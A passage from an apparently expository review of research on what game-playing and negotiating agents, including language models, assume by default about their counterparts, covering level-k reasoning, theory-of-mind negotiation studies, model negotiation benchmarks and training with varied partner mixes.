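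With a pool of 10 and a level-0 demand of 7, demands alternate between 7 and 3. The result depends on whether each agent's level is odd or even:

| | Other demands 7 (even level) | Other demands 3 (odd level) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent demands 7 (even level)** | Deadlock: 0, 0 | 7, 3 |
| **Agent demands 3 (odd level)** | 3, 7 | 3, 3, with 4 units unclaimed |

Two agents concede too much when both expect a tough opponent, and get nothing when both expect an accommodating one. Each further step of reasoning swaps these expectations, so reasoning more deeply does not reduce either risk.

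The cognitive hierarchy model weakens the cycle of high and low demands, but some pairs still deadlock and others still leave part of the pool unclaimed. If players take an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning, those who take one or three steps demand 3 of the 10 units and everyone else demands 7. When these players are paired at random, about 29 percent of pairs deadlock, 21 percent leave 4 units unclaimed, and half divide the pool exactly.

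The cycle can be prevented if the agent assumes by default that the other side's demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A demand of d is then compatible with the other side's with probability (10 − d)/10, so the best demand is 5. The best response to 5 is also 5, so the agent makes the same demand at every higher level. Under the compliant default, by contrast, an agent expects the other to settle for whatever remains, so it demands all 10, and two such agents always deadlock.

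Changing the rules can also make each level's demand distinct. In Zhang and Sarkar's version, the pool is 20, level-0 agents demand all of it, and if the demands don't fit, the agent with the smaller demand still gets 80 percent of what it asked for. The best response to a high demand is then to undercut it by one, so a level-1 agent demands 19 and a level-2 agent 18. Zhang and Sarkar tested four language models on this and three other games against opponents at levels 0 to 9. The models rarely miscalculated a best response. Their errors came from taking the wrong number of reasoning steps, and accuracy fell sharply when they had to infer the opponent's level from its past moves. In the ordinary demand game, a one-step error would be enough to prevent a deal.

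### Orders of theory of mind

In most negotiations, the two sides can revise their offers. In *Negotiating with other minds*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015) studied how deeply an agent should reason in this setting by simulating agents with different orders of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others want and believe. The agents played Colored Trails, a game in which two players trade coloured chips they need to move across a board. A player earns 100 points for each step towards its goal, 500 more for reaching it and 50 for each unused chip. Neither player knows the other's goal. They take turns making offers until one accepts or withdraws, and both lose a point each round.

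An order-0 agent doesn't consider its partner's goals. It only keeps an estimate of how likely the partner is to accept each possible offer. All these estimates start at 1, which is the compliant default, so in its first game the agent asks for every chip. Refusals and counteroffers then lower the estimates. After a counteroffer, the agent multiplies its estimate for each alternative by

(1 − λ)^m,

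where λ is its learning speed, from 0 to 1, and m is the number of colours in which the alternative gives the partner fewer chips than the partner just asked for. If λ is 0.2, an alternative that falls short in two colours keeps 64 percent of its estimated chance.

The learning speed controls how quickly the agent gives up its default. At a speed of 0, it repeats the same offer until its partner makes an acceptable one, and two such agents usually deadlock. But against a partner that adjusts, an order-0 agent earns more by learning more slowly. The game resembles the prisoner's dilemma because both agents have this incentive, and it leads them towards a deadlock that neither wants.

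An order-1 agent considers what it would do in its partner's position and works out the partner's goal from its offers. This prevents the deadlock, but the order-1 agent concedes to a stubborn order-0 partner, which ends up with the larger share. Two order-1 agents can also concede too much to each other, because each assumes that its partner learns as fast as it does. A fast learner therefore expects its partner to give up soon and makes generous offers to keep it negotiating.

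An order-2 agent also considers what its own offers reveal. It usually earned more than an order-1 partner, and pairs of order-2 agents divided the gains fairly evenly. But two order-0 agents with a learning speed of about 0.2 gained over 400 points between them, more than any pair of order-2 agents. That result is unstable, because either agent could earn more by learning more slowly.

The same study had 27 students play eight games against each kind of agent. On average, the students scored 60 points more than the order-0 agents, 50 fewer than the order-1 agents and about the same as the order-2 agents. The order-1 agents did well against people even though they did poorly against a stubborn program.

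Experience can correct a bad default only if the lessons still apply in the next negotiation. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) had two proposers compete to trade with one responder, who could accept only one offer. All three players knew each other's goals, and each proposer made a single offer. The order-0 proposers again began by assuming that the responder would accept any offer, then played 1,000 practice games. The table shows the average gain of a proposer competing with an order-0 rival.

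| | Order-0 proposer | Order-1 proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Same board and goals every game | 14.8 | 16.8 |
| New board and goals every game | 0 | 22.0 |

The order-0 proposer used its records only when exactly the same situation recurred. With 5²⁵ possible boards, that almost never happened, so it kept assuming the responder would comply and asked for every chip. The order-1 proposer could work out what the responder would gain from an offer on any board. The size of the gap between the two proposers partly reflects how the order-0 proposer was designed. The order-0 agents in the 2015 experiments instead grouped offers by the number of chips exchanged and learned from game to game.

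Reasoning further ahead helped proposers up to order 3, but it also made them compete harder. On the fixed board, when both proposers reasoned at order 2 instead of order 0, the responder's gain rose from 21.4 to 28.1 points, while each proposer's gain fell from 15.0 to 14.4.

### When modelling others pays

Vidal and Durfee, who had earlier measured the drawbacks of deep reasoning in the pursuit game, studied its benefits in a market in *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy*. They simulated eight sellers bidding to supply information to five buyers. A buyer learned the quality q only after paying the price p, and valued the purchase at 3q − p. Better quality cost the seller more to produce. The researchers ran each market for 10,000 auctions and repeated it 100 times.

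A level-0 agent in this market learned by trial and error which prices worked. A level-1 agent predicted each other agent's actions from that agent's past behaviour, in effect using a separate population default for each one. When all the sellers offered the same quality, prices settled and a level-1 seller had no advantage over a level-0 one. When quality varied, prices kept moving and the level-1 seller won more often, because it could learn to predict the others faster than a level-0 seller could learn which prices to charge.

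Vidal and Durfee measured volatility as the share of auctions in which the price changed from the one before. The level-1 seller's share of wins rose roughly linearly with volatility. A seller could in principle use volatility to decide whether modelling is worth the effort, but would also need to know the mix of agents, because the slope of the line depended on it.

The level-0 buyers judged a purchase by its price alone, so sellers of poor information could exploit them by charging as much as sellers of good information. Level-1 buyers remembered the quality each seller had supplied. Against them, the level-1 seller did worse than an otherwise identical level-0 seller because it still assumed that buyers were naive and set its prices too high. An agent that reasons from a wrong assumption can therefore earn less than one that does not reason about others at all.

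Modelling also became less valuable as more sellers did it. Once more than four of the eight were at level 1, a level-0 seller earned more than a similar level-1 seller. Vidal concluded that some agents in such a market would probably end up modelling others some of the time.

### Negotiations between language models

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines the two main measures reported in research on language-model negotiators. The deal rate is the share of negotiations that end in agreement. The surplus share is the fraction of the total gain that each side receives. In the pump sale, a buyer that pays 70 receives 40 of the total gain of 50, or 80 percent.

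Agents can reach agreement often and still get poor results. *Mind or Message?* (2026) ran 160 negotiations between model agents. The agents almost always reached a deal, but they lost 20.5 percent of the value available to the two sides together. In 76.6 percent of the deals, they failed to take full advantage of an issue on which both sides wanted the same thing.

The study then kept the transcripts fixed and changed one detail at a time, running 2,880 tests of what a reader would infer. Changing the reader's own stake altered its view of what the partner wanted, even though the partner was the same. Rewriting the tone or changing a label for the partner's status had much less effect. This is good evidence that the agents used their own position to fill gaps in their knowledge. A habit of treating every issue as a conflict could explain why they missed shared interests, but so could other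 mistakes.

Several studies compare models or people without changing what they assume about each other. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers and suppliers bargained in a simulated supply chain, with 240 negotiations for each combination of model and retail price. The buyer's share of the surplus was 39.9 percent at the lower retail price and 52.7 percent at the higher one. With GPT-4o-mini, 15.4 percent of negotiations failed and 11.8 percent ended in irrational deals. The buyer's expected profit was still higher with GPT-4o-mini than with the more capable GPT-5.2, at $2,782 against $2,059, because GPT-5.2 divided the gains more evenly.

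*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared small GPT models with people in a negotiation where the lowest price the seller could accept was 225,000 dollars. People opened near the middle of the range and settled at 230,000. All the model buyers opened at 225,000, and GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini tended to settle there too. That was the best price a buyer could get, though the paper describes opening there as a failure to assert value. The sellers seem to have been the weaker side, since they gave up all their surplus and in some cases revealed their lowest price early.

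*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, GPT-4o agents and statistical agents that used Bayes' rule in a multiplayer bargaining game. The Bayesian agents captured the most surplus. GPT-4o could capture as much as people did, but it made concessions to win acceptance, while people tended to insist on fair exchanges. GPT-4o's concessions could come from a belief that the other side is demanding or from a general habit of agreeing, and we can't tell which from the total surplus alone.

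Other experiments change how an agent behaves or what it wants. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) held a large competition between agents with human-written instructions and rated those instructions for warmth and dominance. Dominant agents claimed more value in the deals they made. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) gave agents greedy, fair or selfless outlooks in 2,700 simulated ultimatum games. A dominant or greedy agent may make the same low offer as one that expects a compliant responder, but for a different reason.

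### Telling an agent about its counterpart

Two studies from 2026 come closer to changing what an agent believes about the other side. In the first, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues had model agents negotiate a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery time and warranty. They told the buyer, the seller, both or neither which terms mattered most to the other side, and ran 100 negotiations for each condition. In the table, a score of 0 means the deal is worth the same to an agent as walking away, and 1 means it is the agent's ideal deal.

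| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer benefited. The seller's fall of 0.044 is less than twice its standard error, so the information may not have hurt the seller, but it didn't help. The agents understood what they were told, since their written reasoning usually identified the other side's priorities correctly by the middle of the negotiation. The sellers then used this knowledge to accommodate the buyer, often without asking for anything in return. When the two sides preferred different models or interiors, the final price was almost the same whether the seller or the buyer gave way.

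The final price depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues also required agents to state, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. Among informed agents, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13 to 20 percent and did not make the deals more efficient.

This experiment changed what agents knew about each other's preferences, but not whether they expected the other side to be generous, stubborn or hostile. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,800 price negotiations each against a simulated counterpart with a hidden price limit, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The best models almost always closed a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much surplus they obtained and how accurately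 they judged the counterpart.

To find out why an agent falls short, Zhang and colleagues compare its results in three conditions. The agent either infers the counterpart's type from its offers and messages, receives the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign, or learns the true type. They compare these results with the best strategy they can compute for the simulation. Suppose an agent earns 20 on its own, 24 with the exact probabilities and 27 when it knows the type, while the best strategy earns 40. Better inference would add 4, and removing the remaining uncertainty would add another 3. The other 13 are lost through how the agent acts on what it knows, so a better default would not recover them. In Cosentino and colleagues' study, sellers knew what the buyer wanted and gave it away, which suggests that this part of the loss can be large.

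## What language-model agents assume about others

A language model acting as an agent often gets the rules of a game but no description of the other player. Unless its developers have given it a default assumption about that player, its assumption comes from training, and researchers have to infer it from the model's choices.

### Fitted levels of reasoning

One approach is to fit economists' models of people to the choices language models make. In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) had six language models play each other in 15 two-player games, four classics such as the prisoner's dilemma and 11 with random payoffs. They searched for the mix of reasoning levels 0 to 3 that best explained the choices. The language models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old.

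The table gives the range of average levels across the six models. In the chat condition, a model first discussed the game with an adviser, another instance of the same model.

| What the model had | Average level, level-k fit | Average level, cognitive hierarchy fit |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs only | 0.66–1.13 | 0.44–1.25 |
| Payoffs and chat | 0.27–0.95 | 0.05–1.05 |
| Payoffs and a record of earlier rounds | 1.03–1.54 | 1.07–1.32 |
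| All three | 0.56–1.08 | 0.42–1.24 |

When the models had only the payoffs, their average reasoning levels were similar to estimates for people, which run from about 0.5 to 1.5. A record of earlier rounds raised every model's level, and chat lowered it for every model except DeepSeek-V3.

These numbers can't show what a model assumes about others by default, because both fits assume that level-0 players choose uniformly. In the pump sale, a buyer with a uniform default bids 80 after one step of reasoning, but so does a buyer that guards against the worst rational ask, and the fits would label both buyers as level 1.

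Liu, Du and colleagues also report that each model's level hardly changed from one opponent to another. When the prompt gave only the payoffs, the levels could hardly have varied, because the models were told nothing about who the opponent was or how it had played. When the models also had a record of earlier rounds, the levels of five of the six models in the level-k fit varied more between opponents, though still not by much.

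In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) studied one family of open models, Qwen 2.5, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo tested 360 combinations of size and four other settings, including prompt wording and temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

In the guessing game, where the target is two-thirds of the average guess, larger models tended to guess lower, which suggests deeper reasoning. The evidence is weak, because two of the six model sizes broke the pattern and the other four would fall in the expected order by chance one time in 24. A higher temperature spread a model's guesses more widely around one number, whereas people's guesses form several clusters.

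Teo counts levels from a level-0 guess of 50, so a level-1 player should guess 33.3. The largest model guessed 44.4 at every temperature, which falls between the level-0 and level-1 guesses. But 44.4 is also two steps from a default in which everyone picks 100, and it is the highest guess that survives two rounds of ruling out numbers that no player has a reason to choose. The model may therefore have reasoned further than Teo's count implies, from a starting point that Teo did not consider.

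### Humans, other models and copies

A more informative test keeps the game the same and changes the description of the opponent. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) tested eight models this way in the guessing game. The table shows the level each model reached most often, where "0" means it went straight to the equilibrium guess of 0.

| Model | No description | Human | Language model | "Yourself" |
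|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Level 2 | Level 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7, extended thinking | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 4 | 0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Level 3 | Level 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 0 | Level 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | Level 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0 | Level 2 | 0 | 0 |

When the opponent was not described, the first five models played much as they did against a human, and the last three played much as they did against another language model. So language models do not share a single default, even in one simple game.

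The models mostly stopped for reasons other than inability, since most of them could respond correctly at much deeper levels when the prompt specified the opponent's level. In some runs, a model worked through extra steps and then returned to a shallower answer. Claude 3.7 with extended thinking did this 37 percent of the time. Some models reasoned that other language models learn from human text and would therefore play about one level above people, so they themselves should play higher still.

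Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, ran a similar test on 28 models, with 50 trials for each description of the opponents. Twenty-one of the models clearly distinguished people from AI systems. Their average guess was 19.0 against humans, 5.4 against "other AI models" and 3.7 against "AI models like you". The other seven, mostly older or smaller, made no clear distinction or showed odd patterns. GPT-3.5, for example, typically guessed 50 against everyone.

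A player who guesses 20 expects an average of about 30. That is a reasonable expectation for people, though the players in Nagel's original experiment averaged about 37. The models seem to have overestimated each other. If all 28 models had played together, the average guess would have been roughly 9 and the winning number about 6, but 13 of the models typically guessed 0.

Kim interprets the lower guesses against opponents described as "AI models like you" as self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the phrase suggests capable opponents, and a model that associates AI with perfect logic would guess lower without considering its own reasoning. The guessing game is also a weak test of beliefs about copies, because copies that all choose the same number tie regardless of which number they choose.

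### How rational models expect people to be

Models may look like better judges of people in the guessing game than they are, because its results are widely published. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested them on thousands of less familiar choices between gambles. For instance, a person might choose between a certain $5 and a 50 percent chance of $12. The gamble is worth $6 on average, but many people would take the $5.

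When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated 0.94 with always picking the option worth more on average. People's actual choices correlated only 0.48 with that rule, and GPT-4o's predictions correlated 0.61 with what people chose. Without step-by-step reasoning, its predictions correlated much less with the rule (0.28), but also less with people's choices (0.48). When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were closer to what people had done.

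People make a similar mistake about each other. In a second experiment, GPT-4o inferred what someone wanted from what they had chosen, and its inferences correlated with people's at 0.97. Both sets of inferences were close to those one would draw by assuming the person had chosen rationally. A model could pick up this assumption from the way people write about one another.

This study tested models from 2024 and used gambles, which have no second player, so it is only indirect evidence about defaults in games. But the same assumption would cost a proposer money in the ultimatum game if it led them to expect a purely self-interested responder, because people often refuse the low offers such a responder would accept.

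### When play contradicts the default

A poor default matters less if the agent drops it once the other player behaves differently than expected. Teo tested this with a public goods game, in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. Every token a player puts into a shared pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so contributing helps the group but costs the contributor 0.6. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens, and in the human comparison data their contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. Contributions by models of every size rose slightly on average, and no combination of settings matched the human decline.

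Teo concludes that the models keep to one level throughout the game instead of revising their beliefs. In a separate test, the prompt stated the others' average contribution. For each extra token in that average, the largest model contributed about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more, much like people who cooperate when others do. The smaller models in this test contributed about 0.1 to 0.3 more. The largest model can therefore act on a belief it is given, so the difficulty would have to be in forming a new belief from earlier rounds.

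But flat contributions are weak evidence of that, because the players in each group were copies of the same model. Suppose each player contributes 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average contribution in the last round. If they all start at 10, they will all contribute 10 in every round, even though each is responding to the others. They never see a contribution that contradicts what they expect. A better test would use partners whose behaviour changes.

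Contributions rose less at higher temperatures and in versions trained to follow instructions. This training also had the largest effect on opening contributions, which were higher in the trained versions. Teo suggests that the training makes models more inclined to cooperate. That could mean they expect others to cooperate, or just that they are more willing to give.

The largest Qwen model kept contributing at all but one temperature, even when the prompt identified the final round. Teo notes that Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found that more capable models stopped cooperating in the last round. This shows that some models take account of the end of a game, but not that they revise their beliefs, because defecting in the last round gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

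Opponents that follow a fixed rule provide a more direct test. In 2023, *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* reported that models failed to learn many simple patterns in rock-paper-scissors. In 2026, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues found in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* that most models adapted to an opponent that always defected within about four rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Stronger models also learned to beat a repeating cycle in rock-paper-scissors.

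Models had more trouble when the opponent's rule was less natural. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared how people and six models played against two rock-paper-scissors bots. The table shows average wins minus losses.

| Bot's rule | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| After a win, repeat the move; after a loss, switch to the move that beats it | +2.0 | +4.5 |
| After a win, switch to the move that loses to it; after a loss, repeat the move | +6.4 | −6.4 |

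A default learned from human play could explain the difference, because people often repeat a winning move and change a losing one. Suppose an agent expects this pattern from the second bot, which has just won with rock. The agent plays paper to beat another rock, but the bot switches to scissors and wins. If the bot had lost with rock, the agent would expect paper and play scissors, and the bot would win by repeating rock. An agent that always expected this pattern would lose every round. The models did better, so they can't have expected it every time. DeepSeek R1 did worst, at −20.3, while Claude 3.7 with extended thinking came out slightly ahead.

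### Reasoning about others or continuing a trend

An agent that improves with experience may still not be reasoning about the other players, because it could simply be continuing a trend in the numbers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, tried to separate the two. In their game, 50 agents see a price and decide whether to join a project. An agent that joins receives

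its own private value + β × (number who join) − price,

and one that stays out receives nothing. Private values are spread evenly between 0 and 49, and β, which is 0.25 or 0.75, determines how much agents depend on each other.

Suppose β is 0.75 and the price is 42.5. In equilibrium, the agents with values above 20 join, about 30 of the 50. An agent with a value of exactly 20 breaks even, since 20 + 0.75 × 30 = 42.5. This cutoff depends on the current price, not on earlier ones.

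The study used six evenly spaced prices for each value of β, chosen so that equilibrium turnout falls by 10 with each step up in price. An agent with a uniform default reacts less to price, because it expects about half the others to join at any price. The table shows how GPT-5 played without any history and how an agent with a uniform default would play.

| | Drop in turnout per price step, β = 0.25 | Drop in turnout per price step, β = 0.75 |
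|---|---|---|
| One step from a uniform default | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Two steps from a uniform default | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 without history | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| Equilibrium | 10 | 10 |

GPT-5 falls between one and two steps of reasoning in both cases. The results fit a uniform default well, but they don't prove that GPT-5 started from one, because random mistakes would also make turnout less sensitive to price.

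Liu, Li and colleagues then showed agents the prices, turnouts and their own payoffs from earlier rounds. They presented the same six prices in rising, falling or fluctuating order. If agents reasoned only from the current game, the order shouldn't affect turnout. The next table shows the typical distance between turnout and equilibrium when agents could see up to three earlier rounds.

| Order of prices | β = 0.25 | β = 0.75 |
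|---|---|---|
| Separate prices, no history | 6.7 | 14.0 |
| Rising | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Falling | 2.1 | 6.4 |
| Jumping, "converging" order | 7.3 | 14.2 |
| Jumping, "diverging" order | 3.3 | 8.8 |

Compared with separate prices, history helped a lot when prices followed a trend and not at all in the converging order. The researchers conclude that the agents were mostly extrapolating. But history also helped in the diverging order, which had no steady trend either. The comparison is also noisy. When β was 0.25, agents in these sequences who saw no history had no way of knowing the order, yet their deviation ranged from 6.2 to 17.2 across orders.

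An agent that uses history may still be reasoning about the other agents. The equilibrium cutoff is the best choice only if the others use it too. If they don't, the agent should learn from past turnout, which replaces its default with a population default. The experiment gives good evidence that GPT-5 used trends, but weaker evidence that it did no reasoning about the others.

### Recall of familiar games

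Many of these experiments use textbook games, so a model could repeat a known answer without predicting anyone's behaviour. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that answered textbook games perfectly. They gave it unnamed zero-sum games with random payoffs and counted a success if at least one of four answers came close to equilibrium.

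| Method | 2 × 2 games | 3 × 3 games | 5 × 5 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Choose every action equally often | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| Choose the single action with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training on solved 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 games | 100% | 97% | 61% |

Showing the original model three solved examples reduced its success on 2 × 2 games from 34 to 10 percent, perhaps because it copied the examples' form. Training on many solved games worked much better and carried over to larger games, so the model could learn more than recall.

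The results are strong evidence that this model's success on famous games came largely from recall, but weaker evidence about larger models or about default assumptions about other agents. The model had to write exact probabilities for both players in a strict format, and a 32-billion-parameter model tested the same way gave a valid answer only 8 percent of the time. An agent can also respond sensibly to a particular opponent without being able to calculate an equilibrium.

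Georgousis and colleagues changed the labels or payoffs of familiar games. When they gave the prisoner's dilemma the labels of the stag hunt, stronger models played much as before, while Mistral Large became less consistent. When they gave it the payoffs of the stag hunt, many models moved towards cooperation, but Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 often stayed cautious. In their version of the stag hunt, hunting hare is the best choice for a player who assumes the other is equally likely to choose either action, so the cautious models may have worked through the new payoffs correctly rather than relied on recall.

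Their result from a modified game of rock-paper-scissors is harder to explain away. They tripled the stakes when rock meets paper, which makes the equilibrium 20 percent rock, 20 percent paper and 60 percent scissors. Many models still played each move about a third of the time. An opponent that always chose paper would win an average of two-thirds of a point per round against these models.

Recall doesn't explain all of the models' performance. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli included a six-by-six game with no story or familiar name, and most models could still respond correctly to an opponent of a stated level. However, the models could have learned their guess of about 20 against humans from published experiments. If so, it would still work as a default assumption about people in the guessing game, but it wouldn't help a model predict people in a game it had never seen.

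*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) uses altered games in which the familiar answer gives a lower payoff. In an altered ultimatum game, the responder gets 40 points for refusing, so it should reject any lower offer. But the same model plays both roles, so if it never offers less than 40 points, the test can't show whether it would refuse such an offer.

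## Training an agent to hold a chosen assumption

Developers rarely give an agent an explicit default. The agent learns one from the partners it meets in training, whether or not anyone chose them for that purpose. Suppose a developer trains the buyer of the pump against simulated sellers, 90 percent of whom ask 70. The buyer learns to bid 70, but if only 80 percent of the sellers had asked 70, it would have learned to bid 80.

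### The partner mix as a default

The mix also affects how an agent interprets a partner's moves. Training favours the policy with the highest average payoff across all the partners, which is also the best policy for an agent that starts with beliefs matching the mix and updates them by Bayes' rule. In the earlier example with 95 percent reciprocators and 5 percent constant defectors, one defection lowered the chance that the partner was a reciprocator to 66 percent. An agent trained with equal numbers of each would act as if the chance were 9 percent after the same defection.

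In self-play, an agent's only partner is a copy of itself, so it learns to expect copies of itself. This is why self-play agents did badly in Hanabi with partners they hadn't trained with. The copy also changes as the agent learns. If a buyer and seller in self-play happen to name 80 more often early in training, each learns to expect 80, and soon both name only 80.

One remedy is to train an agent with a collection of saved partners, which *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, 2021) calls fictitious co-play. The developer trains several agents separately by self-play and saves copies of each at different stages. A new agent then learns a best response to the whole collection. Agents from separate runs have different habits, and the early copies play badly, so the new agent can't rely on one convention or on a skilled partner. Synchronous level-k training produces a similar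 range of skill because all the levels learn at once.

In a two-player cooking game, agents trained by fictitious co-play scored significantly higher with unfamiliar agents and with people than agents trained by ordinary self-play. They also outscored agents trained with a model of human players, although their own training used no human data. People said they preferred the fictitious co-play agents as partners.

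Training with a set of partners prepares an agent only for the kinds of behaviour those partners show. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) introduced GAMMA, which learns to generate new partners from recordings of cooperation and trains an agent with them. Agents trained this way did better with unfamiliar people than agents trained by fictitious co-play. But when the recordings came from a simulated population called CoMeDi, the GAMMA agent never learned any strategy that used tomatoes, and neither did an agent trained directly with that population. Both had in effect learned to expect partners who don't cook with tomatoes, and both did poorly with people.

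### A mix of learners and random partners

Players in a cooking game want the same thing. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, asked what partner mix would lead self-interested agents to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their games last 100 rounds, with these payoffs in each round:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
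|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Agent defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each learning agent plays half its games with another learning agent and half with a random partner that doesn't learn. A random partner has five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The learning agents receive no label for their partner, so they have to work out what it is like from its moves.

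The learning agents are sequence models, networks that read the whole history of a game before choosing the next move. Their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed during a game, but an agent can still adapt because its choice depends on the history. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Weis and colleagues used two training methods. The first, A2C, makes actions more likely if they earned more than the agent expected. The second, predictive policy improvement, trains the network to predict the next action, observation and reward. The agent then uses its own predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead and chooses action a with a probability proportional to

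p(a | history) × e^(βQ(a)),

where p is its prediction of its own action, Q(a) is the simulated payoff and β controls how strongly payoffs affect the choice. The anchored policies for Diplomacy have the same form, but they stay close to human play, while this one stays close to the agent's own past play. The network starts by learning from 200,000 games between random partners. It then goes through 30 phases of training, with 20,000 new games in each.

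With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. The random partners alone can't explain this, because defection usually earns more against them. Their chance of cooperating averages one-half whatever the agent does, so on average always defecting earns 1 a round against them and always cooperating earns 0. In the long run, always cooperating beats always defecting against only about 7 percent of them.

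### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

To find out where the cooperation came from, Weis and colleagues trained agents in separate steps. They first trained an agent only with random partners. When they tested it against fixed strategies, it moved to the best response within a single game. The test strategies were defined by five numbers, as the training partners' strategies were, so this shows only that the agent can identify familiar kinds of partner.

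They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it. William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 2012. With the payoffs above, for example, an extorter could follow this rule:

- if the other player defected in the last round, defect;
- if the other player cooperated, cooperate with probability 5/7.

A player who always defects against this rule earns nothing in the long run. One who always cooperates earns 3/7, or about 0.43 a round, which is the most any player can earn against it. The extorter then earns 9/7, or about 1.29, three times as much. An agent that adapts to its partner by looking for its best response is therefore open to extortion, because it will cooperate even though the split is unequal. A constant defector would leave the extorter with nothing.

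In the experiment, the extorter earned about 0.9 a round with predictive policy improvement and about 1.25 with A2C, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. Weis and colleagues think that either the frozen agent was harder to exploit under predictive policy improvement or A2C found a better way to exploit its frozen agent. The A2C agent played irregularly, so it may have found a more complicated weakness than the one the simple rule above exploits.

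In the third step, two extorters trained against each other. If both followed the 5/7 rule, they would soon end up in mutual defection and earn nothing. Either could then raise its payoff from 0 to 0.43 by always cooperating, so each one's rule gives the other an incentive to cooperate. The trained extorters also adapted during the game, and each pushed the other towards cooperation. Weight updates then reinforced this change, so they started later games more cooperatively.

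The result of this step depends partly on the training method. The step led to cooperation with predictive policy improvement. With A2C, the agents moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later returned to mutual defection.

When agents train with the full mix, games with random partners keep them adaptive, and games with other learners turn the resulting attempts at extortion into cooperation. Partway through training, the agents started by trying to extort each other, then cooperated more as the game went on. They mostly defected against random partners that didn't reward cooperation.

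### What happens without the varied partners

Weis and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the set-up. When the learning agents played only other learning agents, they ended in mutual defection. For predictive policy improvement, the researchers also changed the games that the network learned from at the start, so we can't tell from that test alone which change mattered. But A2C doesn't use those games, and its agents also ended in mutual defection.

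The second test kept the same mix of partners but told each agent who its partner was. The agent received either a random partner's five probabilities or a marker showing that the partner was another learner. This also led to mutual defection. With that information, an agent can learn one response for each random partner and a separate one for learners. Its response to learners then develops as if it had trained only with learners, which leads to defection. Varied partners therefore aren't enough to prevent mutual defection unless the agents are also unsure which partner they face, so that what they learn from one kind carries over to the other.

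The experiments use one game with a fixed number of rounds and a small network with 128 hidden units. A player who knows which round is last has no reason to cooperate in it, and therefore none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Weis and colleagues say that their small networks treat 100 rounds much like an endless game, but a more capable agent might not. They also suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that the same process could make language models cooperate, because those models also adapt in context and learn from varied behaviour.

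Weis and colleagues also describe how this kind of training can settle into a predictive equilibrium, where each agent's model is the best available prediction of the play that the agents' models produce. They proved that such an equilibrium exists under standard conditions if agents can randomise over models, as does a local version in which small changes to a model don't improve it. Both kinds can be bad for the agents. For example, if two agents expect defection and therefore defect, their training data will confirm the expectation. An agent can therefore learn a default that is accurate only because everyone shares it.

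### Training language models through games

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, by self-play in three games: tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker called Kuhn poker, and a small version of Hanabi. They then tested it in a harder game of each type. One model played every role. Because some roles are easier than others, the training compared each result with the average for the same role:

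credit for a turn = total reward from that turn onwards − average for that role.

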